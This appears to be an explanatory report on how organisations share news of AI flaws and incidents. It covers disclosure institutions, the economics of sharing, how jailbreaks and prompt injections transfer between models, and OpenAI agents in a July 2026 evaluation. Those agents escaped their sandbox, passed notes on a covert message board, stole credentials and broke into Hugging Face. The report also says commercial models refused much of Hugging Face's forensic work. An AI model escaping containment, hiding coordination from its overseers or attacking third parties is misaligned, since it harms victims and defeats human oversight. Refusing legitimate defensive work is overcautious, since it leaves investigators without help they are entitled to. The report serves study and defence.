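# Sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents

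## Flaws, incidents and the routes by which news of them can travel

Information sharing about AI risks means that the organisations that build, use, study and regulate AI tell each other about flaws in AI systems, attacks on those systems and harm involving them. Ordinary software security has had institutions for sharing such information since 1988. The AI field has adopted their terms and some of their methods, but these suit AI only in part, and a person who finds a flaw in one company's model often has no reliable way to tell everyone else exposed to it.

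A developer builds and trains an AI model, while a deployer uses a model in its own product or operations. For example, a bank is a deployer when it runs a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI. Many companies are both developers and deployers.

### What counts as a flaw and what counts as an incident

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not it has caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats flaws as the broadest category, because a flaw requires neither an attacker nor a victim. For example, a recruitment model that scores women's applications lower than men's, against its developer's stated policy, has a flaw even if no employer has used it yet.

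A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In 2023 Google researchers found that certain prompts made ChatGPT print passages of its training data, a case that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee discuss in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, also exploit vulnerabilities.

An incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or the system fails or acts wrongly, and harm, loss or a policy violation follows. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives as one example an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

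Others define an incident differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD requires actual harm for an incident and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) is about security and covers only incidents caused by attacks. The blocked deletion is therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, a hazard under the OECD's and outside the scope of *Mind the Gap*.

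AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, make the problem worse. The US government's standards agency, NIST, asked companies in 2026 how to secure them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both said existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Such harm does not look like a breach, because nobody has broken in. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed one category for attacks on AI, such as model theft or the poisoning of training data, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, which would include harm caused by an authorised agent. Both definitions are still working drafts, and a count of "AI incidents" means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

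### Sharing, reporting and response

At the same workshop, Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI developers support. According to the abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), he complained that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably and then design mechanisms that suit none of them. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief published two days earlier, had explained the differences.

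| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | From the moment someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | Legal duty, sometimes voluntary | The affected organisation's own plans |

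Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has used a stolen password to copy part of a model. In this case, response means cancelling the password and checking what else the intruder accessed. Reporting means notifying a regulator. Sharing means telling other developers which IP addresses the intruder connected from, so they can search their own records. One incident can require all three within a day, from different people in the company.

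The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, mostly because of incentives. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will share less with a group if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum also argues that broad reporting duties bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels. It also warns that a duty to report does not give the authority any capacity to act on the reports it receives.

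The Forum's members are the companies that reporting laws would bind, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising, but part of its argument has independent support. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. The prospect of a fine deters people from reporting candidly, which a learning system needs them to do. Wei and Heim propose running several systems side by side. The Federal Aviation Administration alone maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees. This supports having separate channels for learning and accountability, but it does not show that the compulsory channel should be narrow.

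### Four routes

Rival developers can tell each other about flaws and attacks. They have reason to want this information, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and an intruder who has stolen from one developer may try another. They also have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet.

News of a flaw or incident can travel along the supply chain, from developers to deployers and their customers, and back again. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and which other groups have adapted for medical use. A weakness in the original may survive in the adapted version, whose makers Meta may not know. Reports from deployers to developers matter as much, because deployers see how a model behaves in settings its developer never tested. To use such a report, the developer needs to know which version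 the deployer was running and how the deployer accessed it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) favours central bodies that route each report by tag, so that Meta could, for example, subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3".

Governments are a third destination. A company may voluntarily brief an agency about a new threat, which is sharing, or send a formal notice required by law. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

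Researchers and the public both supply and receive information. Outside researchers find many flaws, and volunteers keep public databases of incidents, largely from press coverage. There are many places to send reports. According to a presentation at the NIST workshop, roughly 23 bodies are involved in incident reporting and about five in vulnerability databases.

News of a flaw rarely passes from one route to another. According to Longpre and colleagues, organisations that receive a report of an AI flaw do not by default pass it to anyone else. A researcher whose attack works on five companies' models has to find five reporting channels and write five reports, and the deployers who rent those models may still not hear about the attack.

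### How software security handles the same problem

Software companies faced this problem decades earlier, and three institutions came out of it.

Coordinated disclosure means telling affected vendors about a flaw privately, giving them time to fix it and then publishing. The oldest coordinator is CERT/CC, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University. APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* recounts that DARPA, the US defence research agency, formed it as the Computer Emergency Response Team after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet in 1988. Someone who finds a flaw can write to the vendor directly or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which identifies and contacts the other vendors whose products share the flaw. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes the process as a loop in which whoever holds the information keeps asking what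 to do with it and "who else should I tell?" until there is nobody left to tell.

The waiting period is a compromise. CERT/CC (2000) adopted a policy of publishing every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could shorten the period if there was evidence that attackers were already using the flaw, or lengthen it if the fix required changes to a technical standard. It would not distribute working attack code. CERT/CC argued that publishing even without a patch was necessary because researchers who see no responsible route to disclosure feel forced to go public themselves, to put pressure on the vendor. The Google researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data waited longer, telling OpenAI privately and publishing 90 days later. Cattell and colleagues note that following the process also shows a researcher's good faith and helps to avoid legal conflict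 with the vendor.

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that gives each vulnerability in it one identifier, which a vendor can quote in its patch notes and a customer can look up. In the late 1990s, according to the CVE Program, each security product and database had its own names for the same vulnerabilities, so comparing the output of two tools took a lot of manual work. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a common list in January 1999. The public list opened that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Separate systems build on the identifier to name the affected products, classify the underlying weakness and score severity. MITRE shares the work of issuing identifiers with other organisations. By the programme's 25th anniversary, more than 400 authorised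 organisations in 40 countries were producing records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

CVE is under strain even in handling ordinary software. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures had passed that number by mid-November. In September the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which funds the programme, published a plan to improve the quality of the records. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) doubted the plan, partly because it did not address the problem of software identifiers. Funding has also been uncertain. MITRE's contract to run CVE nearly lapsed in April 2025, and *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's role into law.

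Information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, deal more with attacks than with products. They originated in a directive that President Clinton signed in May 1998, which encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up bodies for exchanging threat information. The financial sector opened one in 1999, and energy, health and other sectors also have them. A member that detects an attack sends the centre indicators, which are technical traces, such as an address, an account or a stolen credential, that others can look for in their own records. Staff check the material, usually remove the sender's name and circulate it to the other members, often with a label that limits how far they may forward it. This confidentiality makes a bank willing to admit an intrusion to its competitors, but it also means that organisations outside the membership may learn of the attack late or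 never.

### Why AI flaws fit these institutions badly

Several groups want to copy these systems for AI. In filings to NIST that the Technology Policy Institute summarised, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a vulnerability database modelled on CVE, and the Agentic Futures Initiative wanted sharing across sectors through ISACs. Bieringer and colleagues think that adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail". Their reasons, and those of Cattell and colleagues, mainly concern three properties of AI models.

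Flaws in AI models are harder to confirm than conventional vulnerabilities. A conventional vulnerability is either present in the code or absent, and a vendor can confirm it by repeating the steps in the report. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and everyone expects some of its answers to be wrong. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly worthless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. For cases between those extremes, somebody has to decide statistically whether a set of bad outputs amounts to a flaw. Developers also update hosted models without showing users a version number, so the behaviour may have changed by the time anyone checks a report.

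There is often no patch, either. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) points out that a fix may require prohibitively expensive retraining, and that vendors may have to offer users guidance on living with the risk instead. This weakens the case for a waiting period, which assumes that a repair is coming. Publishing after 45 or 90 days may give attackers a method that still works, while staying silent leaves deployers unable to protect themselves. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which developers could use in their next round of hardening, though deployers would remain exposed until that round was finished.

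One flaw may affect many products. CERT/CC faced this problem with a notice about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An attacker can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, by subtly altering its inputs. CERT/CC asked whom it should notify, since the inventors of the method had not deployed anything and there was no list of the companies that had deployed classifiers trained this way. The seriousness of such a flaw also depends on where the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues observe that confusing red with green is a nuisance in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples but a danger in a self-driving car. A single severity score would therefore mislead the owner of one of the two systems.

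Developers rarely let outsiders inspect the model or data that would confirm a report. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the same weakness on a public model instead, but this works only if the investigators have correctly identified the cause.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from other software flaws. It found that 36 per cent of the 264 AI vendors it studied had no disclosure channel, a gap that ordinary practice could close. The existing system for reporting software flaws works well enough when the fault lies in the code around a model. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, received a CVE number for a flaw that let attackers run their own code. The system works less well when the fault lies in what the model has learned. When the firm Skylight Cyber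 found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector in 2019, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never got a CVE number. CERT/CC's specialists now review reports of AI flaws and can coordinate disclosure among the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

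## Why organisations keep attacks and flaws to themselves

Even with somewhere to send a warning, a company may have little reason to send one. A developer that discovers an attack on its model pays for the investigation, but most of the benefit of a warning goes to other companies, including its competitors. Economists studied this problem for ordinary computer security in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to join ISACs.

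### Free riding and competition

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms, A and B, that each protect one set of data. Spending more on security makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns. When one firm shares information, part of its security spending also protects the other. For example, A might pass on the results of an investigation that B would otherwise have had to pay for. A chooses its spending x_A to minimise P(x_A, θ_B x_B) × L + x_A, where P is the probability of a breach, L is the loss from one, x_B is B's spending, and θ_B is the fraction of its security knowledge that B shares. In the model, sharing is free, and neither firm gains or loses customers when the other suffers a breach.

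Both firms are better off if somebody can force them both to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $10 million alone, and both must share half of what they learn, each spends about $6.7 million and gets the same protection. In other versions, security may rise or fall, but each firm's total expected cost always falls.

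Sharing breaks down when each firm decides for itself how much to share. If A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend the full $10 million, but A needs to spend only $5 million because half of what B learns still reaches it. B now pays $10 million whether it shares or not, so the slightest inconvenience would make it stop. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives neither firm will share anything.

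They reach this result without assuming any lawsuits, leaks or embarrassment. They also leave out the possibility that A profits when B suffers a breach, which they note would be another reason for silence. As a remedy, they suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the other's actual losses and pay each a fixed subsidy, so that each gains by protecting the other. To set the subsidy, the body would have to know what each firm stood to lose and how its spending affected its risk, and rival AI developers are unlikely to reveal either. The little evidence available at the time fitted the theory. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC.

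*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products. They choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Shared information may leak and drive customers away, but customers who know that the firms cooperate on security trust both of them more and buy more. Under these assumptions, sharing by one firm encourages sharing by the other. Firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes, because the extra demand relieves the pressure to cut prices. They still share less than would be best for society, because neither firm counts the benefit to its rival or to customers.

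This result could be encouraging for AI, where many deployers can switch from one developer's model to another's, but it depends on how customers react. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share nothing if news of the cooperation reduces demand. They also find weaker incentives when sharing lowers a rival's cost of serving each extra customer, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it. Neither paper tests its theory on data, and both leave out deployers, outside researchers, and flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which are common in AI.

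### A worked example

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what difference the rules of an exchange can make. Developers A and B each discover one new attack a month. A warning saves the recipient $500,000, because the recipient can block the attack before anyone uses it. Sending a warning costs the sender $200,000 in staff time, legal review and the risk of a leak. The table gives each developer's monthly gain or loss compared with both staying silent.

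| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains $300,000; B gains $300,000 | A loses $200,000; B gains $500,000 |
| **A stays silent** | A gains $500,000; B loses $200,000 | Neither gains anything |

The two developers do best overall when both share. But whatever B does, A is $200,000 better off staying silent, and the same is true for B, so neither shares. If an attack on B would also bring A $100,000 worth of new customers, the cost to A of warning B rises to $300,000.

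A sharing body can change the outcome by passing warnings only to members that contribute. If B shares, A gains $300,000 by sharing and nothing by staying silent, so A shares. If B is silent, A would spend $200,000 and receive nothing by sharing, so both may stay silent. The rule can therefore sustain an exchange, but somebody has to start one. Gal-Or and Ghose find that a firm that commits before its rival shares more than if both chose at once, because its commitment encourages the rival to follow. The rule is also easy to cheat, because a member can send in a trivial report that took no effort and still collect warnings worth $500,000.

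Developers who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain sharing without a formal rule. Suppose each developer shares for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other goes silent. Let δ be the probability that the arrangement survives for another month. Continued sharing is then worth $300,000 / (1 − δ) to each developer, while going silent earns $500,000 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays if δ is at least 0.4, which is the cost of a warning divided by its value. For companies that expect to deal with each other for years, δ should be well above 0.4.

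A can't easily tell when B is holding back, because a month without a warning may only mean that B found nothing. If A takes six months to realise, B collects $500,000 six times, and δ has to be at least 0.86.

This assumes that an attack on A's model would also have worked on B's. If only half of attacks work on both models, a warning is worth $250,000 on average and δ has to be at least 0.8. If fewer than 40 per cent do, sharing costs the two developers more than it saves them.

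### Whether an attack on one model works on another

Many attacks transfer between models, though unevenly. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that successful attacks often worked on other models too, and that models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. It warns of correlated failures, in which one attack defeats many systems.

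A later Gray Swan competition measured more closely how well attacks transfer from one model to another. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 of these on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of tries against each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

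These figures probably overstate natural transfer somewhat, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. But the difference between the two directions is very large, and the same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition.

This asymmetry weakens the case for reciprocal sharing. The developer with the most robust model has the most useful warnings to give and the least to gain from other people's. Suppose in the example 60 per cent of the attacks A discovers work on B's model, but only 1 per cent of B's work on A's. A would be spending $200,000 a month to receive warnings worth $5,000. B could threaten to stop sharing, but A would lose little if it did. A's warnings would still be worth $300,000 a month to B, so the two developers together would gain if A sent them. But B would have to pay A or offer it something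 else in return.

Access to the competition data was also restricted. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, yet each participating developer received attack data only for its own models and for open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Only the British and American government AI institutes received the full set. The developers had the general findings, but not the attacks that had worked on their rivals' closed models and might have worked on their own.

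Attacks also transferred between models in more recent experiments. *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned on one target and then succeeded against frontier models it had not trained on, including GPT-6-Luna. *NameTrap* (2026) used misleading variable names to get coding agents to write insecure code. Names prepared with one model worked at least once on a different model in about two-thirds of 261 pairings, and in about a quarter they worked better on the new target than on the original. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on a model they have access to without knowing which one their victim uses.

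*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 language models. The most effective 10 per cent of jailbreak prompts on one model were on average about 93 per cent as effective on another model trained by the same recipe, and 92 per cent as effective on one trained by a different recipe. Much of this similarity came from the prompt's general template and the harmful behaviour it asked for. With those effects removed, the similarity between models fell to 0.42 for the same recipe and 0.37 for different ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

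Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks using one template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that describes such a template may therefore give others most of the benefit of full disclosure, even if it keeps the exact prompts to itself.

None of this applies to indicators such as a stolen password. Their value to another developer depends on whether the same intruder is targeting both companies, no matter how different their models are.

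### Legal and commercial risks

The $200,000 in the example stands for several separate worries, and a company's lawyers may weigh them more heavily than its engineers do.

Fear of liability is an obvious reason for companies to keep flaws to themselves. If a company warns a rival about a flaw, the warning is a dated record that the company knew, and a customer who is later harmed could use it in court. Gal-Or and Ghose describe American firms in the early 2000s worrying about liability for information they had shared in good faith. The firms also feared that anything they gave a government agency might become public under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress created a liability shield for some sharing of cyber threat information in 2015, but a jailbreak or a biased model is not obviously a cyber threat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists liability,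 competition law and contracts as legal barriers that need resolving for AI.

Disclosing an attack can damage an organisation's reputation even if nobody sues. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that some security breaches significantly reduced the market value of the firms involved. Sharing in confidence reduces this risk only if the recipients keep the information secret, and they have not always done so. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT/CC, claiming that CERT/CC had passed NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties. Around the same time, according to Gal-Or and Ghose, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

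Competition law makes rivals careful about any regular exchange of information. Gal-Or and Ghose show why authorities might worry. In their analysis, firms gain from sharing partly because it weakens price competition, and society benefits from security coordination only if the firms do not go on to coordinate prices. A conversation about a failed safeguard can easily turn to when the next model will be ready or what the repair will cost. Gekker and colleagues recommend a clear boundary between security cooperation and commercial matters. The leading developers' agreement through the Frontier Model Forum is partly an attempt to set such limits in advance.

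Contracts with customers can also hinder sharing. For example, evidence of an attack on a bank's assistant is likely to include the bank's instructions to the model and its customers' conversations, which the developer may have promised to keep confidential. Removing this material or getting the bank's permission takes time. Developers also protect their own secrets. Bieringer and colleagues point out that revealing a model can weaken its legal protection as intellectual property. They also list the question of who owns an AI vulnerability as unsolved. A deployer may think that the developer should report it, while the developer thinks that the deployer configured the system badly.

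Silence is sometimes a sensible precaution, because a leaked description of a working attack helps attackers as much as defenders. Bieringer and colleagues note that existing AI incident reports lack the information needed to weigh that risk against the benefits of immediate sharing. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of them against Qwen and none of which had worked on a closed model. An exchange becomes more useful as it gains members, but each new member is also another possible source of leaks. The risk is greatest for flaws that have no patch.

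### Attacks that nobody notices, and attacks that nobody reports

A company cannot share what it has not detected. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Comissoneru, Swann and Xia, 2020) reports that most of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems or respond to them.

Agents have made attacks harder to detect because an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give a final answer that shows no sign of it. In 32 of Dziemian and colleagues' 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did both. For example, a user who asks for a summary of urgent emails might receive one that looks normal, even though the agent has marked a message about a contract deadline as read. The record of the agent's actions would show this, but such records are often too long for a person to check.

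It is hard to establish how often companies notice an attack and do not disclose it, and survey results differ even on how common attacks are. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an academic survey of practitioners, gave what it called the first estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered, and concluded that they were less common than conventional security incidents.

The more recent figures come from HiddenLayer, a company that sells products for detecting attacks on AI. In its survey of 250 IT leaders about 2024, 74 per cent said their organisation had definitely had an AI breach that year, up from 67 per cent the year before. Its next survey, HiddenLayer (2026), covered 250 IT and security leaders. Of these, 31 per cent did not know whether their organisation had had an AI breach in the previous 12 months, and 53 per cent admitted withholding a breach report for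 fear of a backlash.

HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in reporting high numbers, and it counts a broad range of incidents as breaches. The source of breaches that respondents named most often was malware hidden in public collections of models and code, which many people would call an ordinary software attack. HiddenLayer also does not say in its summary whom the respondents had failed to tell, and keeping a breach from a regulator is different from keeping it from competitors. The 53 per cent figure is weak evidence about how much information developers share with each other, but it suggests that some companies hide incidents because they fear for their reputations.

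In the same survey, 85 per cent of respondents supported mandatory disclosure, although more than half had withheld a report. At least 38 per cent must therefore have done both. HiddenLayer calls this hypocrisy, but the worked example suggests a more charitable explanation, that a company can lose by being the only one to disclose and still gain from a rule that makes every company disclose.

### How experts rank the problem

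*AI Security Priorities* is the most systematic attempt so far to establish how much sharing matters compared with other work on AI security. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research organisation RAND led the exercise. They first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added their own ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

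"Information and incident sharing" ranked second in importance among 68 projects, behind a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI. It ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated by dividing importance by effort, then by one more than the number of existing projects.

The project in second place combines three that Gekker and colleagues merged after the scoring. The one that had originally come second was for governments to share threat intelligence with AI developers. Better infrastructure for sharing across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI, had come seventh in importance. It scored 0.08 for cost-effectiveness, against 0.59 for the third project, which was to recommend protocols for sharing incidents. The experts therefore put more weight on governments warning developers than on developers warning each other.

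The ranking is also sensitive to individual opinions. The organisers converted the ratings before averaging them, counting a 4 as 10 points and a 5 as 100. With 14 people scoring, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by more than six points, and only about nine points separated second place from seventh. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may amplify extreme ratings, and that recruiting through professional networks may have skewed the panel.

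They also declare conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, including two who founded it and own shares, and a fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that several of the recommendations, including those on security testing, audits and standards, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Sharing is not among the examples they give, so these interests probably did little to raise its rank. RAND gave the disclosure to the independent reviewers who checked the paper.

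Gekker and colleagues write that the main problem is a lack of institutions rather than a lack of awareness. The work of Gordon and colleagues suggests that an institution alone is not enough, since members of the ISACs of their day shared little. Gekker and colleagues partly address this objection by recommending membership fees, expected contributions and reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership, which resemble the contributor-only rule in the example. Someone would still have to judge whether a member's contribution was useful, which requires knowledge of both machine learning and security. Gekker and colleagues say that few people have both.

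## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated for about a week without knowing whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and found out that the agents were its own when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

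Most of the evidence about OpenAI's side comes from the company itself, chiefly from its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review therefore leaves out the days when OpenAI detected the incident and told Hugging Face.

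| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Knew nothing | Did not know that its agents had reached the internet |
| 13 | Knew that an intruder had been in its systems | Did not know about the intrusion |
| 16 | Announced that the intruder was an AI agent, but did not know whose | Learned of the attack from the announcement, by the next day at the latest |
| 17 | Received an enquiry from OpenAI, a customer | Wanted to know whether the attack affected its data |
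| 19 | Still did not know whose agents they were | Discovered that its agents were attacking its own systems |
| 20 | Learned that the agents were OpenAI's | Learned the same |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the agents could do, and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog software product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Two models powered the agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never intended to release.

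OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and on 26 May some of them used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

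On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. Testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or did not see why it mattered. The responders on 27 June had already traced it, but the information had not passed from one part of OpenAI to another. Sharing information between companies could not have fixed this.

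On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had also emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the two employees said no new security measures followed.

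### Two companies, one intrusion

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board, where other agents could get them. From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents that took part.

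Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts. By then the agents had had a weekend to work, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not reliably do so before.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public about the attack. It outlined how the intruder had got in, advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and said that Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement. The company had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it or who was running it. The notice did not list any addresses, accounts or hostnames that other companies could look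 for in their records.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that someone had taken control of Artifactory during a test of AI agents. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have connected that finding with the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face.

OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity on its own systems. Agents in an ExploitGym run were breaking into OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. They had no reason yet to link this activity to Hugging Face.

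### How the companies matched their evidence

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's security team found that agents had been keeping stolen material in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The files from the account included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident.

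Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its evidence included the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

These matches vary in strength. Stolen credentials circulate, so two unrelated attackers could have had the same ones, and OpenAI concluded from that match only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared account is somewhat better evidence, but the agents had found its credentials in a public archive of leaked text, where anyone else could have found them. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and the three matches together made coincidence unlikely.

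Members of an ISAC exchange indicators like these three. OpenAI was not looking for the Hugging Face attacker when it contacted Hugging Face. If OpenAI had cancelled the tests and cleaned up its own systems without telling Hugging Face about the credentials, the match might have taken much longer.

OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, welcoming the collaboration. OpenAI came forward quickly, but Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so it could hardly have stayed silent. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would come forward if nobody else could identify it. OpenAI soon faced the kind of legal consequences that deter companies from disclosing. By late August, the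 Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

### Commercial models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face could recognise the stolen credentials, the Artifactory hostname and the Organization 1 account because it had analysed the attack in detail. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators and separate real damage from decoys.

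Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models in its first notice. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

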